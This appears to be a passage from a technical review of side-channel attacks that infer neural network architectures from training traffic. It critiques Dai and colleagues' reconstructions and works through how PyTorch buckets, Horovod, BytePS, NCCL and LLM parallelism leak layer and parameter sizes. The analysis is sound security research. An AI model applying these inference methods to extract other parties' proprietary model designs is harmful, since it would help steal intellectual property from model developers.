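Dai and colleagues compared three reconstructions with the original models. OverFeat-fast, like AlexNet, is an image classifier with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers.

| Model | Property | Original | Reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Number of filters | 64, 192, 384, 256, 256 | 64, 192, 384, 256, 256 |
| AlexNet | Filter width | 11, 5, 3, 3, 3 | 10, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
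| AlexNet | Fully connected outputs | 4,096, 4,096, 100 | 4,096, 4,096, 121 |
| OverFeat-fast | Number of filters | 96, 256, 512, 1,024, 1,024 | 96, 256, 512, 1,024, 1,024 |
| OverFeat-fast | Filter width | 11, 5, 3, 3, 3 | 10, 4, 3, 3, 2 |
| OverFeat-fast | Fully connected outputs | 3,072, 4,096, 1,000 | 3,072, 4,096, 1,024 |
| MLP-1 | Fully connected outputs | 4,096 in eight layers, then 2,000, 1,000 | 4,096 in eight layers, then 1,984, 1,024 |

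The reconstructions have the right number of filters in all ten convolutional layers but the right filter width in only five. Those five layers all use filters of width 3, and the attack got the width wrong in every layer with larger filters.

The average size errors are too small to explain why AlexNet's second layer was recovered with filters 3 wide instead of 5. With 64 input channels and 192 filters, a layer of 5 × 5 filters has 307,200 weights, while a layer of 3 × 3 filters has 110,592, or 64% fewer. The average error for layers of this size was 1.48%, which would change the calculated width from 5 to about 4.96 or 5.04.

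Errors in the estimated bias sizes don't explain it either. Suppose the attack overestimated the first layer's biases by 70.4%, the average error for the smallest tensors, and the second layer's by 1.48%. The second layer's filters would then come out 3.8 wide, closer to the published 3, but the first layer's would be 8.4 wide instead of the published 10. For the first layer's width to round to 10, the attack must have counted no more than 85 filters there. For the second layer's width to then round to 3, it would have to overestimate that layer's 192 filters by more than 50%.

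Dai and colleagues don't discuss the error, but a misplaced boundary between the second and third layers could explain it. If the attack assigned 64% of the second layer's weights to the third layer, the second layer would appear to have 3 × 3 filters. The third layer's calculated filter width would rise from 3 to 3.4, which still rounds to the correct answer. The published averages don't rule this out. The seven VGG models alone have 99 convolutional and fully connected layers, most of them in the same size range, so a single error of 64% would add less than one percentage point to the average.

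The results for OverFeat-fast are also hard to explain. If every tensor measured 41 bytes too large, the calculated widths of the last three convolutional layers would be 2.91, 2.96 and 2.97. Rounding to the nearest whole number would give 3 for all three, and dropping the fraction would give 2, so neither method gives the published widths of 3, 3 and 2.

### Rounding to multiples of 64

Some errors probably come from Dai and colleagues' rounding to multiples of 64 rather than from their measurements. The multiples of 64 on either side of 2,000 are 1,984 and 2,048, so rounding can't give the right answer for MLP-1's ninth layer, however accurate the measurement, or for layers with 1,000 outputs.

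The rule comes from Yan and colleagues, who used it only for the number of filters in convolutional layers. For fully connected layers, they assumed that the number of outputs was a power of two between 256 and 8,192. That assumption would also have failed for 2,000 and 1,000, and for the 3,072 outputs in OverFeat-fast.

Dai and colleagues don't apply the rounding rule consistently. For LeNet-4 they round the size in bytes, while for MLP-1 they seem to round the number of outputs. Rounding MLP-1's biases in bytes would have kept the correct answer, because 2,000 biases are 8,000 bytes, which is already a multiple of 64 (125 × 64). The 96 filters in OverFeat-fast and the 121 outputs in the reconstructed AlexNet aren't multiples of 64, so they either left those numbers alone or corrected them in some other way. They don't explain how an attacker who doesn't know the answer would decide when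 to use the rule.

Even when the true size is a multiple of 64, the nearest multiple may be the wrong one. For LeNet-4, the measurement of 105 bytes is closer to 128 than to the correct 64. Dai and colleagues keep both multiples, so each fully connected layer doubles the number of candidate designs. The ten layers of MLP-1 produce 1,024 candidates, and none of them is the real model.

The weight tensors would have given more accurate output counts. MLP-1's ninth layer has 8,192,000 weights and 4,096 inputs, and dividing the weights by the inputs gives exactly 2,000 outputs. An extra 41 bytes would only change the result to 2,000.0025. The same division gives 1,000 for the last layer of MLP-1 and 100 for the last layer of AlexNet. The traffic therefore contained enough information to correct all four wrong output counts in the table, as long as the attack had separated the weights from the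 biases.

### Was the attack more than 90% accurate?

Dai and colleagues report in their abstract that they reconstructed hyperparameters, the settings that make up the architecture, with more than 90% accuracy. They don't say how they calculated this figure, and it isn't in any of their tables.

The three printed reconstructions list 82 settings: the layers' types, numbers of filters or outputs, filter widths and, for most layers, activation functions. Of these, 72 (88%) match the original exactly. The ten mismatches include one activation function, in the second layer of MLP-1, which the attack identified as a sigmoid instead of ReLU.

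The layer types and activation functions depend on the power readings. The other 36 settings were calculated from tensor sizes, and 27 of them (75%) are correct.

Other ways of calculating accuracy do give more than 90%. Dai and colleagues say they also recovered every convolutional and fully connected layer of VGG-16, though they don't print the reconstruction. Including its layer types, sizes and filter widths raises the overall figure to 92%. They may instead have measured how close each answer was. The 36 settings calculated from tensor sizes differ from the true values by less than 4% on average, because most are exactly right and several others are close.

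All these figures leave out stride, padding and pooling, which the attack doesn't recover. The paper concludes that the attack can fully recover the size of every tensor, which is more than its results show.

A more practical measure is how well a reconstructed model works. Dai and colleagues say they trained the reconstructed models on the original data to compare their accuracy, but they don't report the results. A filter 10 wide instead of 11 might make little difference to someone who wants a similar model, but it matters more to someone who wants to know exactly what a competitor built.

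### Background activity

Dai and colleagues tested whether other programs would disrupt the attack by running a busy Redis database on one of the workers while it trained MLP-1, VGG-11 and VGG-16. The database used 15% to 25% of the memory, and the worker handled between about 9,400 and 14,300 packets per second.

The attack still located the forward pass, which lasted 2.8 to 7.3 seconds, to within 1.2 to 3.7 milliseconds. Its estimates of each layer's running time were off by 1% to 6% on average, except for the last layer, where the error ranged from 4% to 23%. The last layers are fully connected and take only about 2 milliseconds, so even a short delay is a large fraction of their duration. Errors generally increased as the database used more memory.

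The researchers didn't report tensor sizes with the database running, so the test doesn't show whether background traffic makes those sizes less accurate. But locating the forward pass begins with the silent period, so the test gives some evidence that the attack can find training steps in busy traffic. An observer who can see addresses and port numbers could probably discard the database's packets anyway. Congestion that delays or drops the training packets themselves would be harder to deal with.

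### Comparison with two other attacks

Dai and colleagues compare their attack with two that use other side channels, and describe them inaccurately in places. The cache attack by Yan and colleagues targeted trained models running on a processor shared with the attacker's program. It revealed padding, where the picture shrank, and some skip connections. The traffic attack recovers none of these. The traffic and power attack can distinguish sigmoid functions from tanh, another activation function, which Dai and colleagues say the cache attack can't do.

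With the cache attack, Yan and colleagues narrowed VGG-16's five distinct layers down to 16 possible designs when the model used the OpenBLAS mathematics library. With Intel's library, 64 or 1,936 designs remained, depending on how they monitored the cache. They estimated that training all 16 OpenBLAS candidates would cost about $2,000, assuming two days for each on a $3-an-hour graphics processor. Dai and colleagues say that the attack can fully reconstruct VGG-16, but it left more than one candidate in each of these tests.

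The traffic attack leaves many more possibilities. By Dai and colleagues' formula, AlexNet's five convolutional layers have about 4 million combinations of stride, padding and pooling position, without counting the different ways each pooling layer could work. At the same cost per candidate, training them all would cost more than $570 million. An attacker would try common settings first, and the image size rules out many combinations. But the formula fixes the filter widths at their estimated values, two of which are wrong, so the real AlexNet isn't among the 4 million.

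The other comparison is with *CSI NN*, in which Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) held an electromagnetic probe close to a microcontroller, a type of small processor found in wearable devices. Dai and colleagues describe the target as a model in training, but Batina and colleagues attacked models that had already been trained. They could send known inputs and measure how the chip's emissions changed, which let them recover the learned weights as well as the architecture.

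They also compared the accuracy of their copies with that of the originals. A model with four hidden layers of 200 units each classified 98.16% of handwritten digits correctly, and its copy classified 98.15% correctly. For a small convolutional model, the accuracies were 78.47% and 78.11%. Dai and colleagues mark layer types and filters as information that Batina and colleagues don't mention, even though the electromagnetic attack covered that convolutional model.

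Ranking the three attacks by the number of properties they recover would be misleading because they require different kinds of access and information. The cache attack requires a program on the same processor, and the electromagnetic attack requires physical access to the device and known inputs. The traffic attack requires a packet recording from the start of training and, to recover layer types, a program on the worker. *SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks that use physical measurements, notes that such attacks depend heavily on the hardware and rely on different assumptions about the attacker.

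### Which systems the results apply to

The attack depends partly on specific hardware and software, although Dai and colleagues describe the training patterns they exploit as independent of both. The order of the backward pass is the same everywhere, but the attack also uses the length of MXNet's pull requests, MXNet's two-step warm-up and Intel's power counters. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that Intel's protections against power side channels could make the attack fail.

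The reconstruction covered only models whose layers form a single chain. The power test on unseen models included ResNets, which have skip connections, but only to classify their layers by type. Neither the traffic nor the power readings showed how layers connect within a block.

The researchers didn't try the attack on graphics processors, which developers normally use to train large models. They expect the memory peaks between layers to be even clearer there, but the counters they read measure the main processor and its memory, not a separate graphics card. Measuring tensor sizes might carry over more easily, because the pull requests come from MXNet's messaging rather than the processor. But faster calculation would shorten the silent period and could make it harder to distinguish from other gaps.

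Using a single server also made the traffic simpler. According to Apache MXNet's documentation, with several servers, MXNet splits each large tensor (by default, one with a size of at least 1,000,000) among all of them and sends each smaller tensor to a randomly chosen server. An observer on the worker's cable could still add up the pieces, but someone watching one server would see only part of each large tensor and would miss many of the biases.

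The Apache Software Foundation retired MXNet in September 2023 (Apache Software Foundation, *Apache MXNet*), a month before Dai and colleagues presented the attack at a conference. The code has been read-only since November 2023 (Apache MXNet repository). Anyone can still download it and repeat the experiment, but no independent group appears to have published a replication.

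## Does the inference still work with allreduce and merged gradients?

The inference only partly works. An observer can probably still measure the size of the whole gradient and of the largest layers, but usually can't separate the smaller layers. This conclusion is based on calculations from the software's published rules. No published experiment appears to have recovered a model's layers one by one from allreduce traffic.

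The closest published attacks recover coarser information than the architecture. *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning* identifies only the type of model. *FLINT* (2026) does something similar with 5G radio signals. *NVBleed* (Marquez, 2025) uses the links between GPUs to distinguish 18 scientific and deep-learning programs. *Collective Communication Profiling of Modern-day Machine Learning Workloads* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2025) logs the sizes of exchanges for VGG11, ResNet18 and several language models, but it does so by modifying the communication library, which an outside observer can't do.

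### How frameworks merge and split gradients

Many small exchanges take longer than a few large ones, so PyTorch collects gradients in buckets and runs one allreduce per bucket. In Debian's copy of PyTorch's *reducer.cpp*, the code adds a tensor to the current bucket, then closes the bucket if its size has reached a limit. The code never splits a tensor, so a bucket can end up far larger than the limit.

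By default, the limit is 1 MiB (1,048,576 bytes) for the first bucket and 25 MiB (26,214,400 bytes) for the rest. These defaults appear in Debian's *reducer.h*, from an older release, and in PyTorch's source code from 2024. Developers can change both limits.

In the small three-layer model described earlier, the last layer's gradient is 20,040 bytes and the middle layer's is 1,002,000 bytes. Their total of 1,022,040 bytes is just under the first limit, so the bucket stays open and the first layer's 2,002,000 bytes go into it too. The observer sees one exchange of about 3 MB instead of three separate ones.

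In the first training step, PyTorch normally runs a single allreduce for all the gradients after the backward pass, because it hasn't yet recorded the order in which they become ready. It uses that order to divide the gradients into buckets from the second step onwards. MXNet instead sends layers separately for about two steps and then starts to group them. An observer who misses the start of a job loses much less with PyTorch than with MXNet, because the same PyTorch buckets recur at every later step and the observer can compare thousands of measurements of each.

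Horovod, another widely used library for data-parallel training, groups gradients by when they become ready. According to Horovod's *Tensor Fusion*, the software regularly checks which tensors are ready, copies as many as fit into a buffer of 128 MB by default, and runs one allreduce on them. Horovod may therefore send the gradients of the same layers together in one training step and separately in the next.

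Oddly, this variation could help an observer. Suppose Horovod merges the last two layers of the small model in one step and the first two in another:

| Step | First exchange | Second exchange |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,022,040 bytes | 2,002,000 bytes |
| B | 20,040 bytes | 3,004,000 bytes |

Step B gives the last layer's size, step A gives the first layer's, and subtracting 20,040 from 1,022,040 gives the middle layer's. Every boundary between exchanges is also a boundary between tensors, so an observer who collects boundaries from many steps recovers more of the list. This requires the tensors to leave in the same order each time and the measurements to be accurate enough to tell different boundaries apart.

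Some settings make the grouping more or less variable. Horovod's grouped allreduce lets developers fix which tensors are sent together, which would remove the variation. An optional feature described in Horovod's *Autotune* tries different buffer sizes and checking intervals early in training, then keeps the fastest combination. The early steps might therefore show boundaries that later ones don't. Setting the buffer size to zero turns merging off, so each tensor gets its own allreduce.

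BytePS, a system that uses servers to combine gradients, instead splits large tensors into pieces of 4,096,000 bytes by default. The largest weight tensor of VGG-16, at 411,041,792 bytes, would become 100 full pieces and one of 1,441,792 bytes. If the pieces arrive in order, the short one marks the end of the tensor and the observer can add them up. This fails for the weights of VGG-16's last layer, because their 16,384,000 bytes fill exactly four pieces and leave no short one to mark the end. BytePS can also have its servers handle higher-priority tensors first, which may mix pieces of different tensors. Splitting is still less of an obstacle than merging, because an observer can add up pieces without knowing anything about the model but needs further information to divide a merged total.

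### VGG-16 in PyTorch's buckets

VGG-16 has 138,357,544 parameters, and nearly 90% of them are in its three fully connected layers. The following table applies PyTorch's default rule to the model from the second step onwards. It assumes that each gradient value takes four bytes and that each layer's bias gradients become ready just before its weight gradients.

| Bucket | Layers | Size in bytes |
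|---|---|---|
| 1 | Third fully connected layer | 16,388,000 |
| 2 | Second fully connected layer | 67,125,248 |
| 3 | First fully connected layer | 411,058,176 |
| 4 | Convolutional layers 13 to 11 | 28,317,696 |
| 5 | Convolutional layers 10 to 6 | 28,319,744 |
| 6 | Convolutional layers 5 to 1 | 2,221,312 |

Each fully connected layer is big enough to fill a bucket by itself. The last one is 16.4 MB, below the usual 25 MiB limit, and gets its own bucket only because the first bucket's limit is lower. The 13 convolutional layers have 14.7 million parameters, or 59 MB, and share the other three buckets.

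An observer who could measure these buckets would get the sizes of three individual layers and three totals for groups of layers. The totals don't show how many layers are in each group. Buckets 4 and 5 differ by only 2,048 bytes, although one contains three layers and the other five.

Even an exact total can fit several designs. Bucket 4 holds 7,079,424 values, which come from three layers that each have 512 input channels and 512 filters of 3 × 3. A single layer with 512 input channels and 1,536 filters of 3 × 3 has the same number of weights and biases. Here the observer can use the next bucket toward the output to rule out the single layer, because the first fully connected layer has 25,088 inputs, which isn't a multiple of 1,536. A model that averages each channel before its fully connected layer might not allow this check.

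Recognising a published model is much easier. The observer can run PyTorch's rule on each candidate and compare the resulting bucket sizes with the traffic. VGG-16 has six bucket sizes to match, and the 411 MB bucket alone would exclude most other image models. Changing the bucket limit would change the groups, but the observer could repeat the calculation with other common limits.

### Factoring a merged total

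As with the merged convolutional layer earlier, an observer can work out a fully connected layer's shape from its combined weights and biases, as long as the total is exact. A layer with n_in inputs and n_out outputs has

T = n_in × n_out + n_out = n_out × (n_in + 1)

parameters. At four bytes per value, bucket 1 contains 4,097,000 parameters, and 4,097,000 = 1,000 × 4,097. The layer therefore could have 1,000 outputs and 4,096 inputs, which is correct.

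The prime factors of 4,097,000 are 2³ × 5³ × 17 × 241, which can form 64 different pairs of outputs and inputs. The neighbouring layers show which pair is right, because the inputs of one layer must equal the outputs of the layer before it. Buckets 1 to 3 contain 4,097,000, 16,781,312 and 102,764,544 parameters. If each bucket holds one fully connected layer with biases, and the layers follow one another, only one set of whole numbers fits all three: 25,088 inputs, then 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 outputs. Exact measurements would therefore recover this part of the model completely, without any assumption about typical layer sizes.

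A tiny error in the byte count can give the wrong layer dimensions. Suppose the observer counts 40 bytes too many in bucket 1, close to the 41-byte surplus that Dai and colleagues found in one small tensor. The bucket then seems to contain 4,097,010 parameters. The pair of factors closest to the real ones is now 1,110 × 3,691, so the layer would appear to have 1,110 outputs and 3,690 inputs, which is an 11% error in the number of outputs from a 0.0002% error in the total.

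An observer could detect the mistake from the other buckets. If their totals are exact, even one surplus value in bucket 1 leaves no set of whole numbers that fits all three layers. The total needs to be exact only when both dimensions are unknown and the observer has to factor it. An observer who already knows that the layer has 4,096 inputs can ignore the error, because 4,097,010 / 4,097 is 1,000.002, which rounds to the correct answer of 1,000.

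The order of gradients within a layer matters for the same reason. If the weights became ready before the biases, the last layer's 16,384,000 bytes of weights would close bucket 1 and its 4,000 bytes of biases would go into bucket 2. Bucket 1 would then hold n_in × n_out values instead of n_out × (n_in + 1), and an observer who used the wrong formula would get the wrong shape. PyTorch also has a setting that applies the 1 MiB limit to the last bucket instead of the first. For VGG-16, this setting would change each bucket's size by at most about 16 kB, but it would move some biases into the buckets of neighbouring layers, so an observer who used the wrong formula would again get the wrong shapes.

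### Short messages at the start of training

PyTorch sends some information about the model's structure before and just after the first step. These messages could reveal the layer count that the buckets hide, although nobody appears to have tested this.

In Debian's copy, the workers first check that they have the same model. They exchange the number of parameter tensors, and one worker then broadcasts the dimensions of every tensor. For each dimension, the message contains two eight-byte numbers, one for its length and one for how the values are laid out in memory. The weights of a convolutional layer have four dimensions, those of a fully connected layer have two, and biases have one.

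For VGG-16 that makes 148 numbers, or 1,184 bytes. After the first step, the same worker broadcasts the new bucket assignment, which has a four-byte number for each tensor and one more for the number of buckets. VGG-16 has 32 tensors, so this message is 132 bytes.

An observer who saw both sizes could subtract the extra number from the second message and get 32 tensors. If every layer has one weight tensor and one bias tensor, there are 16 layers. Let c be the number of convolutional layers and f the number of fully connected ones. Then

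c + f = 16 and 8c + 4f + 32 = 148,

which gives 13 convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. A third message lists how many tensors are in each bucket, using four bytes per bucket, so its length of 24 bytes reveals that there are six.

The first broadcast includes the exact shape of every tensor, so an observer who can read unencrypted traffic doesn't need to infer the shapes. If the traffic is encrypted, the observer can see only the lengths of these messages, and the communication library may pad them or send extra bytes with them. The observer also has to pick these short messages, about 1,340 bytes in all for VGG-16, out of the other traffic around the start of a job, including the broadcast of the model's initial parameters.

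### From buckets to bytes on the wire

PyTorch passes each bucket to a communication library, which on Nvidia processors is usually NCCL. Hu and colleagues studied NCCL 2.19.1 and found that it divides the data again before sending it.

NCCL splits each bucket across several channels, which run in parallel on different parts of the GPU. Each channel passes its section through a buffer with eight slots, which hold up to 512 KiB each for large messages. The packets therefore come in bursts whose size depends on NCCL's buffers and channels, and a burst can contain the end of one tensor and the beginning of another. Channels may send their data through different network cards, so an observer on one cable might see only part of a bucket.

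Adding up the bursts gives the number of bytes sent, which still isn't the size of the bucket. With a ring,

bytes sent = M × 2(N − 1)/N × p

where M is the size of the bucket, N is the number of processors in the ring, and p is the overhead of NCCL's protocol, the method it uses to signal that data have arrived. Packet headers and retransmissions come on top.

N is the number of graphics processors, not machines. Gupta and colleagues used four servers with eight processors each. In a ring of all 32 processors, most transfers stay inside a server, and each server sends over the network only what one of its processors passes to the next server, about 1.94 × M. An observer who set N to four would expect 1.5 × M and overestimate the bucket size by 29%.

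The value of p depends on which of three protocols NCCL chooses. The Simple protocol, used mainly for large messages, adds almost nothing, so p is about 1. LL, short for low latency, sends a four-byte flag with every four bytes of data, so p is 2. LL128 uses eight of every 128 bytes for flags, so p is 128/120, or about 1.07. According to Hu and colleagues, NCCL chooses a protocol based on the message size, the processors and the connections between them, and typically uses LL and LL128 for small messages. Different buckets in the same training step can therefore need different corrections. If NCCL used LL128 for VGG-16's last bucket and Simple for the rest, an observer who ignored the protocol would measure the last bucket as 2.37 MB instead of 2.22 MB, but would measure the others correctly.

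NCCL can also use two trees instead of a ring, sending half the data through each. Almost every machine is at the edge of one tree and in the middle of the other. A machine sends one half to its parent in the tree where it is at the edge. In the other tree, if it has two children, it sends the other half up to its parent and a copy of the result down to each child. It therefore sends four halves in total, or 2 × M. Some newer networks can do the addition inside the switches, so each machine needs to send its gradient only once.

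For VGG-16's first bucket of 16.4 MB, the bytes leaving one machine could therefore vary by a factor of two:

| Arrangement | Bytes sent |
|---|---|
| Switches add the gradients | 16.4 MB |
| Ring of 4 processors, Simple | 24.6 MB |
| Ring of 4 processors, LL128 | 26.2 MB |
| Ring of 32 processors, Simple | 31.8 MB |
| Two trees, machine with two children | 32.8 MB |

An observer can narrow this down from the traffic. The endpoints show whether the machines are communicating in a ring or a tree, and the number of machines limits the possible values of N. Someone with similar hardware could also train a known model on the same version of NCCL and measure the ratio. Errors that affect every bucket equally don't change the proportions between buckets, so they matter little if the observer only wants to recognise a published model.

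Recovering an exact total is harder. In each phase of ring allreduce, a processor sends every chunk except one, so when a bucket doesn't divide evenly among the processors, the cables carry slightly different amounts and the formula is only approximate for any one of them. The total payload over all the links in the ring, including those inside the servers, would be exactly 2(N − 1) × M if NCCL added no padding or flags. But an observer on one network cable can't see all those links, so even a perfect recording may not give the four-byte precision that factoring requires.

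On InfiniBand and similar high-speed networks, an observer might not need to count packets. After sending a piece of data, NCCL sends an empty message with the size of the transfer in a control field, which would give the observer the size directly if they could read it. Each size covers only one transfer between buffers, however, so the observer would still have to add the transfers together and decide where each bucket ends.

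Finding where each bucket ends can be hard because PyTorch, although it always starts the buckets in the same order, doesn't wait for one to finish before submitting the next. When VGG-16 trains on four machines with one GPU each and a 10-gigabit network, each machine must send about 617 MB for the 411 MB bucket, which takes roughly half a second. By then the GPUs have probably finished the backward pass through the convolutional layers, so the last three buckets can follow without pauses. The observer might see a single stream of 88 MB, which gives the total for all 13 convolutional layers but not the three bucket sizes. A faster network or slower GPUs would make pauses more likely.

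### When developers compress the gradients

Using two bytes per value instead of four is the simplest form of compression, and it keeps the sizes predictable. PyTorch can do this in two ways, which produce different buckets.

A developer can keep four-byte gradients on the processor and have PyTorch convert each bucket to two-byte numbers just before sending it. PyTorch has already grouped the gradients by their four-byte sizes, so VGG-16 still has six buckets, each half as large. If the parameters and gradients are two-byte numbers from the start, more layers fit under the 25 MiB limit. VGG-16 then has only five buckets, of 8.2, 33.6, 205.5, 27.1 and 2.3 MB. The fourth contains seven convolutional layers.

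An observer could use this difference to infer which number format the developer chose. Under the default limits, PyTorch closes a bucket only when it holds at least 26.2 MB, except for the first and last buckets. If the software converts gradients just before sending them, two of VGG-16's middle buckets are only 14.2 MB on the network, which suggests that the software shrank them after forming them. If the gradients are two bytes each from the start, no middle bucket is below the minimum, and the observer has to guess the format another way.

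Quantisation represents each gradient value with fewer bits, for example eight or fewer. If every value gets the same number of bits, a tensor's compressed size is still proportional to its number of parameters, apart from a few extra bytes for scaling factors. An observer who knows the number of bits can calculate the number of parameters from the compressed size, although the scaling factors may prevent exact factoring of that number. If the software then applies lossless compression, as in a ZIP file, the size depends on the gradient's values and changes from step to step.

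Sparsification sends only some of the values, usually the largest, along with their positions. Its effect depends on how the software chooses them:

- If it sends a fixed share of every tensor, the sizes remain proportional to the tensors. At 1%, with four bytes for each value and four for its position, the whole of VGG-16 comes to about 11 MB.
- If it sends the largest 1% from the entire model, the total stays at 11 MB but the share from each layer varies with the data. The observer can still estimate the number of parameters, but not how they are divided among layers.
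- If it sends every value above a fixed threshold, even the total varies.

Sparsification also changes the conversion from bytes to gradient size. Workers select different positions, so ring allreduce can't add their selections element by element. A common solution is for every worker to collect all the others' selections. In a ring of four, each worker then sends three selections, or about 33 MB in the first case, rather than the 17 MB expected from the usual factor of 1.5.

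Some models have sparse gradients even without compression. A language model usually begins with an embedding table, which has one row of numbers for each token, and a training step changes only the rows for tokens in that step's text. PyTorch has an option to send only those rows, and it puts such a table in its own bucket regardless of size. The size of the exchange then depends on how many different tokens the text contained, so it reveals something about the training data. It may also reveal the table's width. Each additional row adds the same number of bytes (3,072 for 768 four-byte values, plus a few for the row's position), so an observer could compare many steps and look for the row size that accounts for all the differences.

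## What does traffic reveal about the training of large language models?

The traffic between servers can reveal roughly how many parameters a language model has, how many GPUs hold each copy of it and how long a training step takes. It reveals much less about the model's layers. Servers send different data under each kind of parallelism, so an observer first has to identify which kind produced the traffic. Two cloud operators have published systems that do this on production clusters, but neither system measures layers.

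### Which traffic leaves the server

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which consist mainly of a stack of blocks with the same shape. Each block has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Between blocks, the model represents each token by a fixed number of values, called the model's width.

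Tensor parallelism, which splits each block across several GPUs, would give an observer the most direct view of this stack. Avesani and colleagues explain that the basic version needs two allreduces per block in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. An observer who saw this traffic could count the allreduces for one batch and divide by four to get the number of blocks. But operators usually keep this traffic on the fast links inside a server.

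On some newer machines, those links connect a whole rack. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) tested an Nvidia system that connects 72 GPUs this way. An observer on the ordinary network would see none of the traffic among them.

Most of the traffic that leaves the server is gradients. According to *MonkeyTree* (2026), a study of congestion between training jobs, data parallelism sends 7.5 times as much data as pipeline parallelism for a Llama model and 29.4 times as much for a GPT model.

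### Gradients and the total number of parameters

When a copy of the model spans several GPUs, each GPU exchanges gradients only with the GPUs that hold the same part of the other copies. An observer who can measure the size of the gradient for every part can add up those sizes to get the size of the whole model.

Raffi and colleagues built a benchmark that sends messages of realistic sizes without running the models. One of its examples is Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, divided into eight pipeline stages. Each GPU contributes 2.008 GB of gradients, at two bytes per value, so the model has

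8 × 2.008 billion / 2 = 8.03 billion parameters.

For the larger Llama 3 70B, each copy spans 32 GPUs and each GPU contributes 4.4 GB, which gives 70.4 billion parameters. The observer doesn't need to know how the developer divided those 32 GPUs between tensor and pipeline parallelism.

The benchmark divides the model evenly, but real stages differ in size, which can reveal the model's width. Llama 3 8B has 32 blocks of 218 million parameters each, an embedding table at the start and an output layer of the same size at the end. With four blocks per stage, each middle stage would have 872 million parameters and each end stage about 1.4 billion. The difference, 525 million, is the model's vocabulary size multiplied by its width. An observer who guesses that the developer used the published Llama 3 vocabulary of 128,256 tokens can divide the difference by that number to get a width of 4,096.

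This fails if the developer gives the end stages fewer blocks to balance the work, as Avesani and colleagues do in one of their examples. A stage's total parameter count also doesn't show how many blocks it contains, because four blocks of 218 million parameters each have the same total as two blocks of 436 million.

Even the duration of a burst can give a rough parameter count. Avesani and colleagues trained a GPT-2-sized model on up to seven machines, with one GPU each and 10-gigabit links, and recorded the traffic with a packet-capture program. With seven machines, exchanging the gradients took 340 milliseconds, long enough for each machine to send 425 MB. By the ring formula, that corresponds to a gradient of 248 MB, or 124 million parameters at two bytes per value, compared with the model's actual count of about 128 million.

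The reported times of 170 milliseconds for two machines and 250 milliseconds for four give only 106 and 104 million parameters. Sending a full 256 MB over a link of this speed takes at least 205 milliseconds, so the reported times may leave out transfers that overlapped with calculation.

The size of a model's checkpoints, the copies that developers save during training, offers another way to estimate its parameter count. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a Japanese cluster designed for jobs such as training a 70-billion-parameter model, where the job writes several terabytes to storage every hour. A checkpoint usually contains other training state besides the parameters, so an observer would have to guess the number of bytes per parameter. Someone watching only the GPU network wouldn't see the checkpoints, because the cluster has a separate storage network.

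### Pipeline transfers mostly reveal training settings

A pipeline passes activations from one stage to the next in small portions of the batch, called micro-batches. If a micro-batch has b sequences of T tokens and the model has width d, each transfer contains

b × T × d × s

bytes, where s is the number of bytes per value. In the benchmark by Raffi and colleagues, a transfer for Llama 3 8B is 67.1 MB, which is one sequence of 8,192 tokens with 4,096 two-byte values per token. Two sequences of 4,096 tokens would produce the same number of bytes, as would one sequence of 4,096 tokens in a model twice as wide.

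Very different models can have identical pipeline traffic. The transfers are 33.6 MB for both Minerva 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, which has about 47 billion parameters.

An observer who knows the width can calculate the number of tokens in each micro-batch, and the number of transfers per step gives the number of micro-batches. Together these give the batch size, which might interest a competitor but isn't part of the architecture.

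### Sharded training gathers one block at a time

Traffic from sharded training can reveal the number of blocks, because the GPUs must gather the slices of each block before running it. In the fullest form of sharding, they usually discard the gathered copy after the forward pass and gather it again for the backward pass.

The size of a Llama 3 8B block follows from its dimensions. Let d be the model's width, k the width of the attention part's keys and values (intermediate arrays that it uses to compare tokens), and f the width of the feed-forward part. The attention part has two matrices of d × d weights and two of d × k, and the feed-forward part has three of d × f. Two normalisation layers add d weights each, and there are no biases. The total is

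P = 2d² + 2dk + 3df + 2d.

With d = 4,096, k = 1,024 and f = 14,336, this comes to 218,112,000 parameters, or 436 MB at two bytes each. If the software treats each block as one unit, the GPUs gather 436 MB for each of the 32 blocks in the forward pass, about 14 GB in all, and again in the backward pass. They also combine and redistribute each block's gradients. An observer who could separate the transfers would see 32 of equal size in each pass, plus transfers of other sizes for the embedding table and output layer.

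These transfers appear between servers only when the GPUs that share a block's slices are in different servers. Raffi and colleagues shard each copy of the model across eight GPUs. With eight GPUs per server, all the gathering could stay inside the server, and the network would carry only the exchange of gradient slices between copies. With four GPUs per server, as on three of the supercomputers they tested, the gathering has to cross the network.

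The developer also chooses how much to gather at once. Raffi and colleagues divide Llama 3 8B into 16 units instead of 32, and each GPU's slice of a unit is 125.5 MB. An observer who added up eight slices and assumed one block per unit would conclude that the model had 16 blocks of about 502 million parameters. Software may also start gathering the next block while the GPUs are working on the current one, which can remove the pauses between transfers.

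Even a perfect measurement of the block's size wouldn't reveal everything inside it. These three designs have exactly the same number of parameters:

| Width d | Key and value width k | Feed-forward width f | Feed-forward matrices | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,024 | 14,336 | 3 | 218,112,000 |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 12,288 | 3 | 218,112,000 |
| 4,096 | 1,024 | 21,504 | 2 | 218,112,000 |

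The first is Llama 3 8B. The second uses a form of attention that needs four times as much memory for keys and values when generating text, and the third has a simpler feed-forward part. All three have plausible dimensions. The total also doesn't depend on the number of attention heads, which are groups of values that attention processes separately, because the matrices are the same size whether 4,096 values are split into 32 heads or 64.

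An exact total does limit the width. Dividing the formula by d gives

P / d = 2d + 2k + 3f + 2.

If d, k and f are all multiples of 64, the block's parameter count P divided by its width d must be 2 more than a multiple of 64. When P is 218,112,000, the only width that works is 4,096. But this result depends on the 8,192 normalisation weights, which are 0.004% of the block, so a small error in measuring P would invalidate it. Without an exact total, the observer has to get the width from another source, such as the size of the embedding table.

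### Reconstructing jobs from flow records

Cloud operators often don't know what their customers are training, which makes it hard to find out why a job has slowed down. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reconstructs the course of training from flow records, which give each transfer's sender, receiver, start time, duration and number of bytes, but not its content. The system has run since October 2024 on a large training platform that the researchers, some of whom work at Huawei Cloud, call Platform-X.

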